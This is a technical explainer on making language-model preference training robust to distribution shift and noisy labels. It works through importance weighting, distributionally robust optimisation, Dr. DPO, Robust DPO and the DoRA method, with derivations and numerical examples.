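A better target sample contains responses that people chose, with the same mix of sources as the training data and similar lengths. If the weights still correlate strongly with length within a single source, the developer has to decide whether people care about length or the correlation comes from how the sample was collected, because the classifier cannot distinguish the two.

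### Capping, flattening and mixing

The usual remedies limit the largest weights, which introduces some bias. The simplest is a cap, which replaces w with D whenever w exceeds D. The weighted data then represent the smaller of Q₀(z) and D · P(z), rescaled to sum to one. The cap removes the most weight from the parts of the target that are rarest in the training data and most need extra weight.

Flattening, which also goes back to Shimodaira, raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. The weighted data then represent a distribution proportional to P^(1−η) · Q₀^η, which lies between the training distribution and the target. When the weights come from a classifier, this is the same as multiplying its log-odds by η (apart from a constant when γ is not 1). If the classifier was overconfident, flattening can bring the weights closer to their true values.

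The relative density ratio, due to Yamada and colleagues, compares the target with a mixture that already contains some of it:

```
w_α(z) = Q₀(z) / [ α Q₀(z) + (1 − α) P(z) ] = w(z) / [ α w(z) + 1 − α ]
```

The weight cannot exceed 1/α. When α = ½ and the two samples are the same size, it equals 2c, where c is the classifier's output, so outputs of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 give weights of 1, 1.8 and 1.98.

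To compare the three, suppose that only 2% of the training answers are short, against 60% in the target. These figures follow from the formulas:

| Weights used | Weight on short answers | Weight on long answers | Share of short answers after weighting | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Full ratio | 30 | 0.41 | 60% | 55 |
| Capped at 10 | 10 | 0.41 | 33% | 166 |
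| Relative, α = 0.1 | 7.7 | 0.43 | 27% | 245 |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 5.5 | 0.64 | 15% | 541 |

In this example, increasing the effective size always moves the data back towards the training distribution. The right compromise depends on the amount of data and how much the developer trusts the estimated ratio. Even good weights can lose much of their effect in large networks that fit nearly every example.

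Much of the older theory assumed that the ratio either has a known upper limit or is known exactly. Liu and colleagues drop both assumptions. They estimate the relative ratio, cap it, and convert it back to an ordinary ratio. They raise the cap as the sample grows, so the bias from capping fades.

However, in the least smooth case that their theorem covers, the error shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/4) at best, so halving it takes about 16 times as many samples. Even this rate requires extremely large weights to be very rare. If only the first m moments of w are finite (the m-th moment is the average of w^m over the training data), the exponent is multiplied by 1 − 4/m, and the bound is useless unless m is above 4.

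Liu and colleagues also need many more unlabelled examples than labelled ones to match the rate that known ratios would allow. In the same least smooth case, the number of unlabelled examples has to grow as the square of the number of labelled ones. They argue that this is reasonable because unlabelled text is abundant, but preference alignment needs samples of responses that people prefer, which are scarcer than ordinary text. The theory covers kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model than a language model.

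### When the models' own probabilities replace the classifier

If both distributions come from language models whose probabilities are available, developers can compute the ratio without a classifier. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this ratio to keep a reward model accurate as reinforcement learning moves the language model away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Without a correction, the reward model's scores can keep rising while response quality stalls or falls, a problem known as overoptimisation.

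The target here is whatever the language model currently writes, since that is where the reward model has to be accurate. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the weight is

```
w = [ π_now(y_w | x) · π_now(y_l | x) ] / [ π_start(y_w | x) · π_start(y_l | x) ]
```

The probabilities of the prompt and the label cancel because both are assumed to stay the same. The method therefore corrects for a shift in responses but not for bias in the labeller.

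In the main experiments, the starting model wrote 278,496 pairs of answers, and a larger reward model labelled them in place of people. Ackermann and colleagues trained a smaller reward model on those labels and then ran reinforcement learning for 100,000 samples. They then computed the weights, retrained the reward model on the same pairs and continued reinforcement learning, for three stages in total. At each new stage, they also updated the reference model for the drift penalty to the latest model.

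On a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, a small open model, the full method beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, averaged over three runs, compared with 62.9% for standard reinforcement learning (PPO) and 43.7% for DPO. On a chatbot task, the gain over PPO was only about three points for each of two models. Total training time rose from 549 to 653 minutes. The larger reward model that labelled the data also judged the outputs, so the win rates measure how well the models learned its preferences. When GPT-4.1 nano did both the labelling and the judging instead, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. People did not rate the outputs in either case.

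The weights may have contributed little to this gain. Ackermann and colleagues used the raw ratios in a two-dimensional toy problem. For text, they used a relative ratio, whose denominator is a mixture containing 10% of the target distribution. This ratio cannot exceed 10, and they raised it to the power 0.001. Since 10^0.001 is about 1.002, no pair could gain more than about 0.2% in weight. Pairs that the current model is much less likely to write lose somewhat more. For example, a ratio of e^(−100) gives a weight of about 0.90. They describe this power as roughly a geometric mean over the tokens of a 106-token answer, but that would require a power nearer 0.01.

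Their ablations, each from a single run, also support the whole procedure better than they support importance weighting. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the new drift reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any reweighting. They did not report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, so retraining alone may explain part of the rest. In another test, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, all above PPO's 64.4% but with no clear trend.

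Ackermann and colleagues also explain why the denominator matters. An earlier method, weighted preference optimisation, multiplies the DPO loss by the current model's probability of each response, without dividing by the starting model's. This adjustment is correct only if the starting model gave every response the same probability. Otherwise, a response that the starting model favoured counts once for appearing often in the data and again for its high probability. Weighted preference optimisation still beat DPO on Pythia 1B summaries, 47.0% to 43.7%.

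The exact ratio is available only when developers know which model wrote each response and can compute its probabilities. Some of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses are closed, and human writing has no computable probability, so developers still need a classifier in those cases.

### Making the ratio the training objective

A language model can also learn the ratio itself, with no separate weights. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, do this by turning the model into the classifier. Their method, DDRO, uses single responses marked as preferred or not preferred, so it doesn't need pairs. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the distributions of the two kinds of response. The derivation assumes that the reference model wrote all of them and that the same share t is preferred for every prompt:

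```
π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻

p⁻/p⁺ = ( π_ref/p⁺ − t ) / (1 − t)
```

The second line follows from the first. Replacing the unknown p⁺ with the trained model π_θ gives an estimate of the ratio, g_θ, which goes into a classification loss:

```
g_θ = ( π_ref/π_θ − t ) / (1 − t)

L(θ) = E_p⁺[ log(1 + g_θ) ] + E_p⁻[ log(1 + 1/g_θ) ]
```

This is the logarithmic loss of a classifier that gives each response a probability of 1/(1 + g_θ) of being preferred. The loss is lowest when g_θ equals the true ratio p⁻/p⁺, which happens exactly when π_θ equals p⁺. The best classifier is therefore also a model that generates preferred responses. Unlike DPO, the method does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

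Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the trained model approaches p⁺ as the amount of data grows, provided the model is flexible enough to represent p⁺. However, their error bound contains the factor 1/m₊², where m₊ is the smallest probability of any preferred response. If one preferred response is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of one half, this factor is at least 10^60, so the bound gives no useful estimate of how much data the model needs to get close to p⁺.

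The ratio can also diverge during training. As π_θ approaches π_ref/t on a rejected response, g_θ approaches zero and the loss goes to infinity. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient and controlled them by passing each example's loss through a function that flattens large values. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that this changes the objective, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies to the version used in practice.

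In experiments on models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, DDRO matched or beat two other methods for unpaired data on four benchmarks that test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness. KTO, one of the two other methods, was slightly ahead on a fifth benchmark, AlpacaEval, the only one that tests which response a judge prefers. Higuchi and Suzuki also split DPO's pairs into single responses for DDRO and report results similar to or slightly better than DPO's.

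Takahashi and colleagues replace the unstable ratio with a relative one. Under the same mixture assumption, with α in place of t, the ratio p⁺/π_ref cannot exceed 1/α, and the trained model's estimate of it is r_θ = π_θ/π_ref. The loss on each response becomes

```
preferred:       (1 + α) log(1 + r_θ) − log r_θ
not preferred:   (1 − α) log(1 + r_θ)
```

Training raises the probability of a preferred response until it reaches 1/α times its starting value. With α = 0.5, training stops raising the probability once it has doubled. For a 100-token response, doubling requires each token's probability to rise by only 0.7% on average, so the limit also keeps the model close to its reference. The multiplier on each example's gradient stays between −1 and 1, so one example with an extreme ratio can't dominate an update.

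The relative method's gains over DDRO depended on the dataset. The researchers measured length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs. On an unpaired dataset derived from UltraFeedback, the relative method reached 17.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.7% for DDRO, and 12.6% with a smaller Llama, compared with 12.1%. On a second dataset, which contains both a preferred and a rejected response for every prompt, the two methods performed about equally. DPO, trained on the paired version of this dataset, did worse than the relative method on both Llama models but clearly better on both Qwen models, with 12.4% against 8.8% on the larger Qwen.

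In both papers, the training responses came from other models, so the assumption about the reference model did not strictly hold. The relative method still worked and was not very sensitive to the choice of α.

Neither method corrects a biased labeller. Takahashi and colleagues define "true human preference" as the distribution of responses that an annotator marked as preferred. When the annotator is a language model, that distribution includes the model's biases. Targeting Q₀ instead would require preferred examples that reflect people's own choices, which are the same scarce data that a classifier needs.

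## How does training against the worst case work?

Guarding against a range of distributions, without a sample from the target, is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Developers choose the set of distributions and then solve

```
min over θ  [ max over Q in U  E_Q[ ℓ(θ, z) ] ]
```

Here ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on example z, and U is the chosen uncertainty set. In this minimax problem, the inner maximization finds the distribution Q in U with the highest expected loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters θ to lower that loss.

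The set U usually contains the distributions near the training distribution P. The most common measure of nearness in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log( Q(z)/P(z) ) ]
```

The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is zero when the distributions Q and P are the same and grows as they become more different. The distributions Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ form a KL ball of radius ρ around P. Uncertainty sets can also be defined with other distances.

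Suppose four training examples have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.0. Average-loss training gives each a weight of 25%, so the mean loss is 1.05. If these are DPO losses, the loss of 3.0 means that the model gives the recorded preference a probability of only e^(−3), or about 5%. The model may handle that kind of request badly, or the label may be wrong.

### Deriving the worst-case weights

The inner problem looks hard because it ranges over whole distributions. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce it to a problem in one number. As in importance weighting, they first replace Q by its density ratio to P, h(z) = Q(z)/P(z):

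```
maximise    E_P[ h ℓ ]
subject to  E_P[ h log h ] ≤ ρ   and   E_P[ h ] = 1
```

The first constraint is the KL ball and the second makes Q a proper distribution. Attaching a multiplier λ to the first and μ to the second gives the Lagrangian:

```
E_P[ h ℓ ] − λ ( E_P[ h log h ] − ρ ) − μ ( E_P[ h ] − 1 )
```

At the maximum, a small change in h(z) for any single example makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to h(z) is zero:

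```
ℓ(z) − λ ( 1 + log h(z) ) − μ = 0

h(z) = exp( ℓ(z)/λ ) / E_P[ exp( ℓ(z)/λ ) ]
```

Solving the first line for h and using E_P[h] = 1 to remove μ gives the second line. The worst-case distribution is therefore proportional to P(z) · exp(ℓ(z)/λ). This has the same form as the solution behind DPO, where the best model is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), but with the loss ℓ in place of the score r.

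Putting this h back into the Lagrangian cancels most of the terms and leaves the dual objective, which depends on λ alone:

```
worst-case loss = min over λ > 0  { λ log E_P[ exp( ℓ/λ ) ] + λρ }
```

Any positive λ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss. Hu and Hong prove this for any loss whose very high values are rare enough for E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] to be finite for some λ. Developers can therefore minimise the bound over θ and λ together instead of searching separately for the worst distribution.

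At λ = 1, the exponentials of the four losses are 1.22, 1.49, 1.82 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 5%, 6%, 7% and 82%. The gradient of the dual objective is the average of the examples' gradients under these weights, so the last example now determines most of each update. If its label is wrong, training mostly teaches the model the wrong preference.

The imbalance is larger for DPO losses because DPO already makes bigger updates on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. The gradient magnitude with respect to a pair's score gap is proportional to 1 − e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the pair's loss. The last example therefore supplies about half of the total gradient magnitude in ordinary DPO and 93% in the worst-case version at λ = 1.

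### What the temperature and the radius control

The temperature λ and the radius ρ are linked. If ρ is fixed, the best λ is the one whose weights lie exactly at distance ρ from P. For the four losses, this gives:

| λ | Weight on the last example | Matching radius ρ | Worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 25% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 39% | 0.05 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.71 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.28 | 2.96 |
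| Near 0 | 100% | 1.39 | 3.00 |

The radius ρ in the last row is log 4, the distance from four equal weights to all the weight on a single example. Increasing ρ beyond this has no further effect.

If a group makes up a share s of the data, the distribution containing only that group lies at distance log(1/s) from P. A radius of 0.71 therefore covers any group that makes up about half the data or more, and covering every group down to 10% takes a radius of 2.3. This helps a developer choose a radius only if they know how small the groups of interest are. Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidance on choosing the radius as a limitation of the method.

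When λ is large, the objective is approximately

```
λ log E_P[ exp( ℓ/λ ) ] ≈ mean loss + (variance of the loss) / 2λ
```

Mild DRO thus penalises uneven performance. The variance of the four losses is 1.29, so at λ = 4 the approximation gives 1.21, close to the exact value of 1.23. It also gives λ ≈ √(variance/2ρ), so the temperature depends on both the spread of the losses and the radius.

Keeping ρ fixed is inconvenient because the matching λ changes whenever the losses do. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) gives this as a reason to fix λ instead, in a different optimisation problem where each candidate solution would otherwise need its own search for λ. Zhu and colleagues fix λ at 1 for DoRA. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) also use a fixed temperature in KLDPO,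 which applies KL-based DRO to DPO. With λ fixed, the term λρ is a constant, so training minimises only λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

Fixing λ replaces the hard limit with a penalty. The objective equals the highest value of E_Q[ℓ] − λ D(Q‖P) over all distributions Q, so Q may move any distance from P, but each unit of divergence subtracts λ from the value being maximized. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, optimal control research uses the same kind of penalty.

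With a fixed λ, the implied radius changes during training. If all four losses halve while λ stays at 1, the weight on the last example falls from 82% to 55% and the implied radius from 0.71 to 0.20. A fixed radius would have halved λ as well, keeping the weight at 82%. The protection from a fixed λ therefore weakens as the model fits the data better. This may be desirable, but the developer no longer guards against a known set of distributions. The same λ also gives stronger protection for a loss with larger values, so results at the same λ are not directly comparable across different losses.

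Like importance weighting, KL-based DRO cannot add examples that are missing from the data. Hu and Hong show that its worst-case loss is infinite for every radius above zero if the loss has a heavy right tail under P, meaning that very high values are too common for the exponential average to be finite at any λ. An estimate from a finite dataset is always finite, but with a heavy tail it would keep growing as more data arrived.

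### Small batches weaken the effect

Language-model training uses a small batch of examples at a time, so Zhu and colleagues take the logarithm of the average of exp(ℓ/λ) within each batch of 32 examples. This gives a biased estimate of the full objective. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the batch values is at most the value for the whole dataset.

For the four losses at λ = 1, the full objective is 1.82, but it averages 1.39 over the six possible batches of two. The last example appears in only half of those batches, so its average weight falls from 82% to 47%. With batches of one, each example gets all the weight in its batch, so the method becomes ordinary average-loss training.

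With b examples per batch, no example can receive more than b times its equal share of the weight over a full pass through the data. With 32,000 pairs and batches of 32, one pair can receive at most 0.1% of the weight, however high its loss. This prevents any single example, whether a bad label or a valuable rare case, from dominating the whole run as it would in the full objective. Wrong labels are still a serious problem if they make up a tenth of the data, because a typical batch of 32 then contains about three of them.

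Larger batches reduce the bias. Developers can also keep a running average of exp(ℓ/λ) across batches and use it as the denominator of the weights. Hu and Hong prove that the sample version of the objective approaches the true one as the sample grows, which supports using more examples in each estimate. Averaging over many small batches doesn't have the same effect.

### "Robust" can also mean ignoring high losses

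Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use almost the same formula for a method called Dr. DPO, with two signs reversed:

```
L = − β′ log E_P[ exp( −ℓ/β′ ) ]
```

Dr. DPO weights each pair in proportion to exp(−ℓ/β′), so pairs with a high loss count for less. At β′ = 1, the four examples receive 39%, 32%, 26% and 2% of the weight. This almost removes the last example, whether its label is wrong or it represents users whom the model serves badly.

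At this default setting, Dr. DPO maximises the average of exp(−ℓ), which is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, since ℓ is minus the logarithm of that probability. DPO maximises the average logarithm instead, which heavily penalises very low probabilities. With Dr. DPO, the largest updates come from pairs where the probability is near one half, and pairs where it is near zero have little effect.

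Wu and colleagues describe this as training against the worst case, but their inner problem maximises the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss, so it selects the nearby distribution that the model fits best. In their two-pair illustration, a pair with a flipped label gets a weight of almost zero. The accompanying theorem is reversed in the same way. Its proof sets an upper limit on the average log-likelihood under a nearby distribution, and therefore a lower limit on the loss, which doesn't prevent the loss from being high.

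They also argue that DPO is already a form of DRO, because the language model maximises reward within a KL ball around the reference model. On that view, a poor reference model calls for a wider search, and so a smaller β. Their experiments on film reviews fit this prediction, with β = 0.01 working better than 0.1 when they fine-tuned the starting model entirely on low-quality text. But this is again a search for the best distribution in the ball, so it is misleading to call it a defence against the worst one.

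Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, put both kinds of robustness on one scale. Their method, tilted empirical risk minimisation, uses a single parameter t that can be positive or negative:

```
R(t) = (1/t) log [ average of exp( t ℓ ) ]
```

Setting t = 1/λ gives KL-based DRO, and setting t = −1/β′ gives Dr. DPO. R(t) approaches the ordinary average as t approaches zero, the largest loss as t goes to infinity, and the smallest loss as t goes to negative infinity. For the four losses, R(t) rises from 0.65 at t = −1 to 1.05 at t = 0 and 1.82 at t = 1.

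Li and colleagues say that the right sign depends on what the outliers are. When fitting a line to data with a few distant points, using a negative t ignores those points, while using a large positive t fits them but makes the line fit all the others less well. The objective is also harder to optimise when t is positive, because its curvature can grow in proportion to t. A small λ, which means a large t, therefore calls for smaller training steps.

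Negative and positive tilts also behave differently when the loss is unbounded. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove that with a negative tilt, the gap between training and population risk still shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate of 1/√n if the loss has finite variance. A positive tilt can give an infinite risk for the same loss.

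Some methods try to train against the worst case while limiting the influence of bad labels. DORO, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2021, discards a set share of examples, those with the highest losses, and then takes the worst case over the rest. If that share is a quarter, it discards the one example of the four with a loss of 3.0, and at λ = 1 the others receive 27%, 33% and 40% of the weight. This makes training less sensitive to bad labels, but the developer has to guess how many there are, and the method may also discard rare valid examples.

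### What each method learns from the same labels

The difference is clearest for a single pair with many labels. Let q be the share of labels that favour the short pizza answer, and p the probability that a flexible model gives to that preference after training. Both DRO objectives are increasing functions of a sum with one term per label, so the best p for this pair doesn't depend on the other pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

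```
DPO:                p/(1−p) = q/(1−q)
KL-based DRO:       p/(1−p) = [ q/(1−q) ]^( λ/(1+λ) )
Dr. DPO, β′ > 1:    p/(1−p) = [ q/(1−q) ]^( β′/(β′−1) )
```

KL-based DRO has an exponent below 1, which moves the preference towards 50%, while Dr. DPO has an exponent above 1, which moves it away from 50%. When Dr. DPO's β′ is 1 or less, the optimum is complete certainty in the majority label.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, uses neither kind of tilt. It assumes that a known share ε of the labels is flipped at random, and corrects for the average effect. With ℓ as the loss on the recorded label and ℓ_rev as the loss if the label were reversed, it trains on

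```
[ (1 − ε) ℓ − ε ℓ_rev ] / (1 − 2ε)
```

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the original labels because the terms for the reversed label cancel. For the single pair, the optimum is p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Two earlier examples are a useful test of training against the worst case. In both, 70% of people prefer the short answer. A careless labeller who flips a fifth of the labels records 62%, and an LLM judge that favours length records 40%.

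| Method | Learned preference from the careless labeller | Learned preference from the biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 40% |
| KL-based DRO, λ = 1 | 56% | 45% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 73% | 31% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 70% | 33% |

Robust DPO recovers the true figure when its assumption holds. Dr. DPO also restores confidence that the random flips had removed, but at β′ = 1 it restores too much. Real training would normally stop before reaching 100%.

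None of the methods raises the judge's 40% for the short answer above 50%. Dr. DPO and Robust DPO make the model more confident in the wrong order. KL-based DRO moves the figure slightly closer to 70%, but only because it moves every figure towards 50%, which makes the first column worse. KL-based DRO is intended for models that have to trade off some kinds of examples against others, where giving more weight to the examples the model handles badly can change how it divides its capacity.

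### The label-flip experiments

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant. They randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training pairs, then trained Pythia 2.8B on the data. They measured preference accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the trained model's implicit score is higher for the preferred response. They also measured a win rate by having GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset.

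| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level, but most of its lead over DPO didn't depend on the noise the experiment added. It led by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points at 40%. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 points over that range, compared with 8.4 for DPO and 7.3 for Robust DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already present in HH. They point out that assuming a 10% flip rate had helped in Robust DPO's own experiments on this dataset.

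Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, and Robust DPO's rose slightly. Wrong labels shouldn't make a model better, so these figures probably contain a lot of random variation, or GPT-4 rewarded some quality that the flips didn't remove.

Wu and colleagues also found that the best β′ fell as noise increased, as the theory predicts. On the larger Llama 2 13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 59.1% for DPO. Dr. DPO adds negligible computation, since the change takes one line of code.

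A later comparison by Zhu and colleagues found much smaller gains. They trained two stronger models on HH without flipping any labels, and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with the dataset's. On Mistral 7B, DPO won 74.8% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 75.2% and Robust DPO 77.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, they won 72.9%, 73.0% and 74.2%. The reported margins of error are between one and just over two points, so Dr. DPO was indistinguishable from DPO, and Robust DPO was modestly ahead of both. These results weaken the idea that HH contains enough random label noise for Dr. DPO to give a reliable improvement, but they don't contradict the earlier results on flipped labels, which Zhu and colleagues did not try to reproduce.

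Random flips are also the easiest kind of error for these methods to handle. They affect all pairs equally and form no pattern for the model to learn, so a flipped pair tends to keep a high loss. But a model can learn a judge's preference for long answers. Once it has, the wrong labels have a low loss and the correct ones have a high loss, so Dr. DPO suppresses the correct ones. Xu and colleagues likewise describe Dr. DPO as a method for corrupted data that doesn't address distribution shift.

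### A rare case or a bad label?

A high loss shows that the model and the label disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose 90% of the labels on some kind of request favour the long answer and 10% favour the short one. Everyone may prefer the long answer, with a tenth of the labels flipped by mistake. Or a tenth of users may want the short answer, with nothing in their prompts to identify them. Both situations produce the same data and losses, so no rule that sets weights from the losses can distinguish them.

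Under the formulas for a single pair, DPO learns from these labels to give the short answer a 10% chance of being preferred. KL-based DRO at λ = 1 raises this to 25%, which lowers the loss on labels favouring the short answer from 2.30 to 1.39 and raises the loss on the others from 0.11 to 0.29. This helps the minority if it is real, and otherwise gives mistaken labels more influence. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 and Robust DPO with ε = 0.1 both reduce the probability to zero. This is correct if the labels favouring the short answer were flipped, but if the minority is real, the model learns to disregard it.

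Distinguishing the two requires information beyond the loss. If developers know which group each user belongs to, they can ignore outliers within a group while still protecting groups with high average losses. Li and colleagues extend tilting to several levels to handle data that is both noisy and unbalanced in this way. Developers can also ask the same person again. People who meant to choose the short answer will usually choose it again, while those who chose it carelessly usually won't. Repeating the question is much less useful with an LLM judge, because its biased verdicts tend to recur.

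## How does DoRA combine classifier weights with worst-case training?

DoRA (Distribution-aware optimization for Robust Alignment), which Zhu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, trains a classifier to recognise responses that resemble the target distribution. This provides some of the information that losses alone can't. The classifier's scores shrink or enlarge each example's loss before DoRA applies the worst-case weighting. This reduces the influence of outliers whose responses look unlike the target, while hard examples with good responses keep their influence. DoRA aims to reduce over-pessimism, the loss of ordinary performance when training guards against outliers or implausible distributions.

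Weight-Decomposed Low-Rank Adaptation, an unrelated 2024 method also called DoRA, is a way to fine-tune a model with little compute. It splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and adjusts them separately (*BiDoRA*, 2024). Both *BiDoRA* and *ChainDoRA* (2026) build on that method.

### The mixture assumption

Zhu and colleagues assume the mixture response shift introduced earlier, which they write as:

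```
P(y | x) = α Q₀(y | x) + β₁ Q₁(y | x) + … + βₙ₋₁ Qₙ₋₁(y | x)
```

Here n is the number of responses per prompt, α is the target's share of those responses, and each βᵢ is another source's share. The shares add up to one, and the βᵢ are unrelated to the β in DPO. If the pizza question has four answers, one might come from Q₀ and the other three from three different models, so each source would have a share of ¼.

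This assumption limits how far the target can be from the training data. Because αQ₀ is part of P, the ratio Q₀/P can't exceed 1/α. With α = ¼, no answer is more than four times as common in the target as in the training data. The assumption also rules out the one failure that reweighting can't repair, which is when a kind of answer that people prefer is missing from the training data altogether. The assumption may be false for a dataset that contains only long pizza recipes.

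The formulas also require the source of each response and each source's share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real responses may not come from a specific, known distribution. In an appendix, they set every share to 1/n.

DoRA keeps all the data and changes how much each prompt counts. Zhu and colleagues argue against training only on the target responses, even if a developer could identify them, because a model also learns from the contrast between better and worse responses.

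### The two phases of the algorithm

In the first phase, Zhu and colleagues train the classifiers. They use BERT, a small language model from 2018 that is popular for text classification. It takes a prompt and a response, and outputs the probability c that the response came from the target. They label the response marked as chosen in the original dataset 1 and the other response 0.

As before, γ · c/(1 − c) turns this probability into an estimate of a density ratio. Each response gets a score, and an average combines the scores into a single calibration factor for the prompt, written here as k:

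```
k(z) = (1/n) [ w₀/α + w₁/β₁ + … + wₙ₋₁/βₙ₋₁ ],      where wᵢ = γᵢ cᵢ / (1 − cᵢ)
```

Each wᵢ is an estimate of Q₀/Qᵢ. The developer computes k for each prompt before preference training starts and keeps it fixed during training.

In the second phase, k multiplies the loss. The inner problem is to maximise E_P[h k ℓ] within the usual KL ball, where h is the density ratio of the worst-case distribution. Since k is a constant for each example, the dual derivation works exactly as before with kℓ in place of ℓ. Training then minimises this quantity on each batch:

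```
L = λ log [ average over the batch of exp( k(z) ℓ(θ, z) / λ ) ]
```

DoRA needs only one loss per prompt, so developers can add it to DPO, to a listwise method or to most other preference losses.

Zhu and colleagues describe the mixture assumption as a refinement of the usual uncertainty set, but the constraint in their final problem is still an ordinary KL ball around P. The classifier changes the loss that training tries to reduce in the worst case, but it doesn't move the centre of the ball towards the target.

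### The factor acts twice

Take the four losses from the previous section, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.0, and suppose that the first three examples have a factor of 1.2 and the last has a factor of 0.2. These factors are invented. The gradient of the objective is

```
∇L = Σ pᵢ kᵢ ∇ℓᵢ,      where pᵢ is proportional to exp( kᵢ ℓᵢ / λ )
```

The factor appears once in the exponent and again as a multiplier, which comes from the chain rule. At λ = 1 the numbers are:

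| Loss ℓ | Factor k | kℓ | Weight from the exponential | Final share of gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 19% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 24% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 30% | 39% |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 27% | 6% |

Without the factor, KL-based DRO gave the last example 82% of the weight. The exponent alone reduces this to 27%, and adding the multiplier reduces it to 6%. If these are DPO losses, the last example's share of the total gradient magnitude falls from 93% to about 15%.

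Multiplying each loss by k, with no worst-case step, would give the last example 5% of the total weight. So in this case the classifier provides almost all the protection against the outlier. The worst-case step mainly affects the other three examples, which would otherwise count equally. It gives the hardest of the three 39% and the easiest 24%.

Because the factor acts twice, DoRA can exaggerate differences between factors. Suppose two examples both have a loss of 1, with factors of 1.8 and 0.2. Under importance weighting, the first counts nine times as much as the second. In DoRA it counts about 45 times as much, because the exponential multiplies that ratio by e^1.6. The ratio moves back towards nine as both losses approach zero.

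### How close is the factor to the true density ratio?

Zhu and colleagues present k as an estimate of how well an example matches human preferences, and don't compare it with the exact ratio Q₀/P. Their mixture assumption is enough to make the comparison. Dividing the mixture equation by Q₀ gives

```
P/Q₀ = α + β₁/w₁ + … + βₙ₋₁/wₙ₋₁

Q₀/P = 1 / ( α + Σ βᵢ/wᵢ ),      where wᵢ = Q₀/Qᵢ
```

DoRA averages wᵢ/βᵢ. This differs from the exact formula, in which a source that supplies 1% of the responses usually has little effect. DoRA divides by that share, which multiplies the source's ratio by 100. Setting all the shares to 1/n avoids this but ignores real differences between the shares.

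The two formulas disagree even when the shares are equal. For a response from a half-and-half mixture of Q₀ and one other source, DoRA's factor is ½(1/0.5 + w/0.5), or 1 + w, because the ratio of Q₀ to itself is 1. The exact ratio is 2w/(1 + w). DoRA therefore gives 10 instead of 1.8 if the response is nine times as common in the target as in the other source, and 1.11 instead of 0.2 if it is one-ninth as common.

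In this mixture the factor is always at least 1, so it never reduces a loss. It can still lower an example's share of the weight by raising other examples' losses more. The factor has no upper limit, although the exact ratio can't exceed 2.

Zhu and colleagues deal with the missing upper limit by adding 1/n to each denominator, and state that the factor then lies between 0 and n. They don't write out the modified formula, but this version gives the limit they state:

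```
k(z) = (1/n) Σ γᵢ cᵢ / [ βᵢ (1 − cᵢ) + 1/n ],      with β₀ = α
```

When cᵢ reaches 1, the first part of the denominator is 0 and the term equals γᵢ · n. The average of n such terms is n only if every γᵢ is 1, meaning each classifier trains on as many target responses as other responses. Pairs meet this condition because each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. If a single classifier trained on one target response and three others per prompt, γ would be 3 and the limit would be 12 instead of 4.

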